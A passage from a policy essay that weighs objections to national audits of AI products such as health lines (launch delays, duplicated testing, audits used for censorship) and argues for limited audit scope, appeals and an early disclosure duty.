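Companies could object that national audits would delay useful products. This is a reasonable concern, since GovAI attributed most late or missing launches in the EU and UK to regulation. A month's delay can also harm health, even when the test finds nothing wrong, because an imperfect health line may be better than none for callers with no doctor nearby. This is a strong argument against holding back a whole model while a small authority tests it, but a much weaker one against a two-week test of one health product, and it doesn't apply to disclosure.

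Another fair complaint is that if every country repeated the same English-language cyber tests, companies would spend a lot of money and learn almost nothing new. E5 was written to stop this kind of waste in medicine. Regulators can avoid it in AI by testing only what is likely to differ and sharing the results with countries that speak the same language.

A government could also use a local audit for censorship. Good market-specific evaluation takes account of what local law treats as harmful, and in some countries that includes criticism of the government. An official could then fail a model for answering a question about a jailed opposition leader and call this a safety finding. Safety and political control can become mixed, as in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values" and require those that can influence public opinion to undergo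 a security assessment.

A law can make this abuse harder by limiting the audit to listed harms such as dangerous medical advice and fraud, requiring the authority to publish its reasons for failing a product, and letting the company appeal to a court. The authority could keep its current questions private so that companies can't train on them, then publish them after replacing them. A regional tester would add some protection because several governments would have to agree on the questions. None of this would stop a government that controls its courts and is determined to censor. But such a government can already block a website without an audit, and the disclosure duty would give it no new power to restrict a model's answers.

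Two businesses in Africa, the phone company Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans, also called for a phased approach to AI regulation, shaped around African conditions, in a policy paper published in October (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation*). Vodacom has a commercial interest in this, because a phone company that builds services on other firms' models would have to pay for many of the local tests, and slower rules would postpone that expense.

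There is still a good argument for introducing the duties in phases. Most of the authorities concerned don't yet have anyone who can design a test, and Kenya's bill met resistance partly because its duties would apply to small start-ups immediately. But if the first phase contained only voluntary principles, the health line could operate for years without anyone testing it. Including the disclosure duty in that phase would make providers supply the information first, and phone companies would be among the main beneficiaries. Local tests of high-risk products could follow once the authority had trained or hired a tester.
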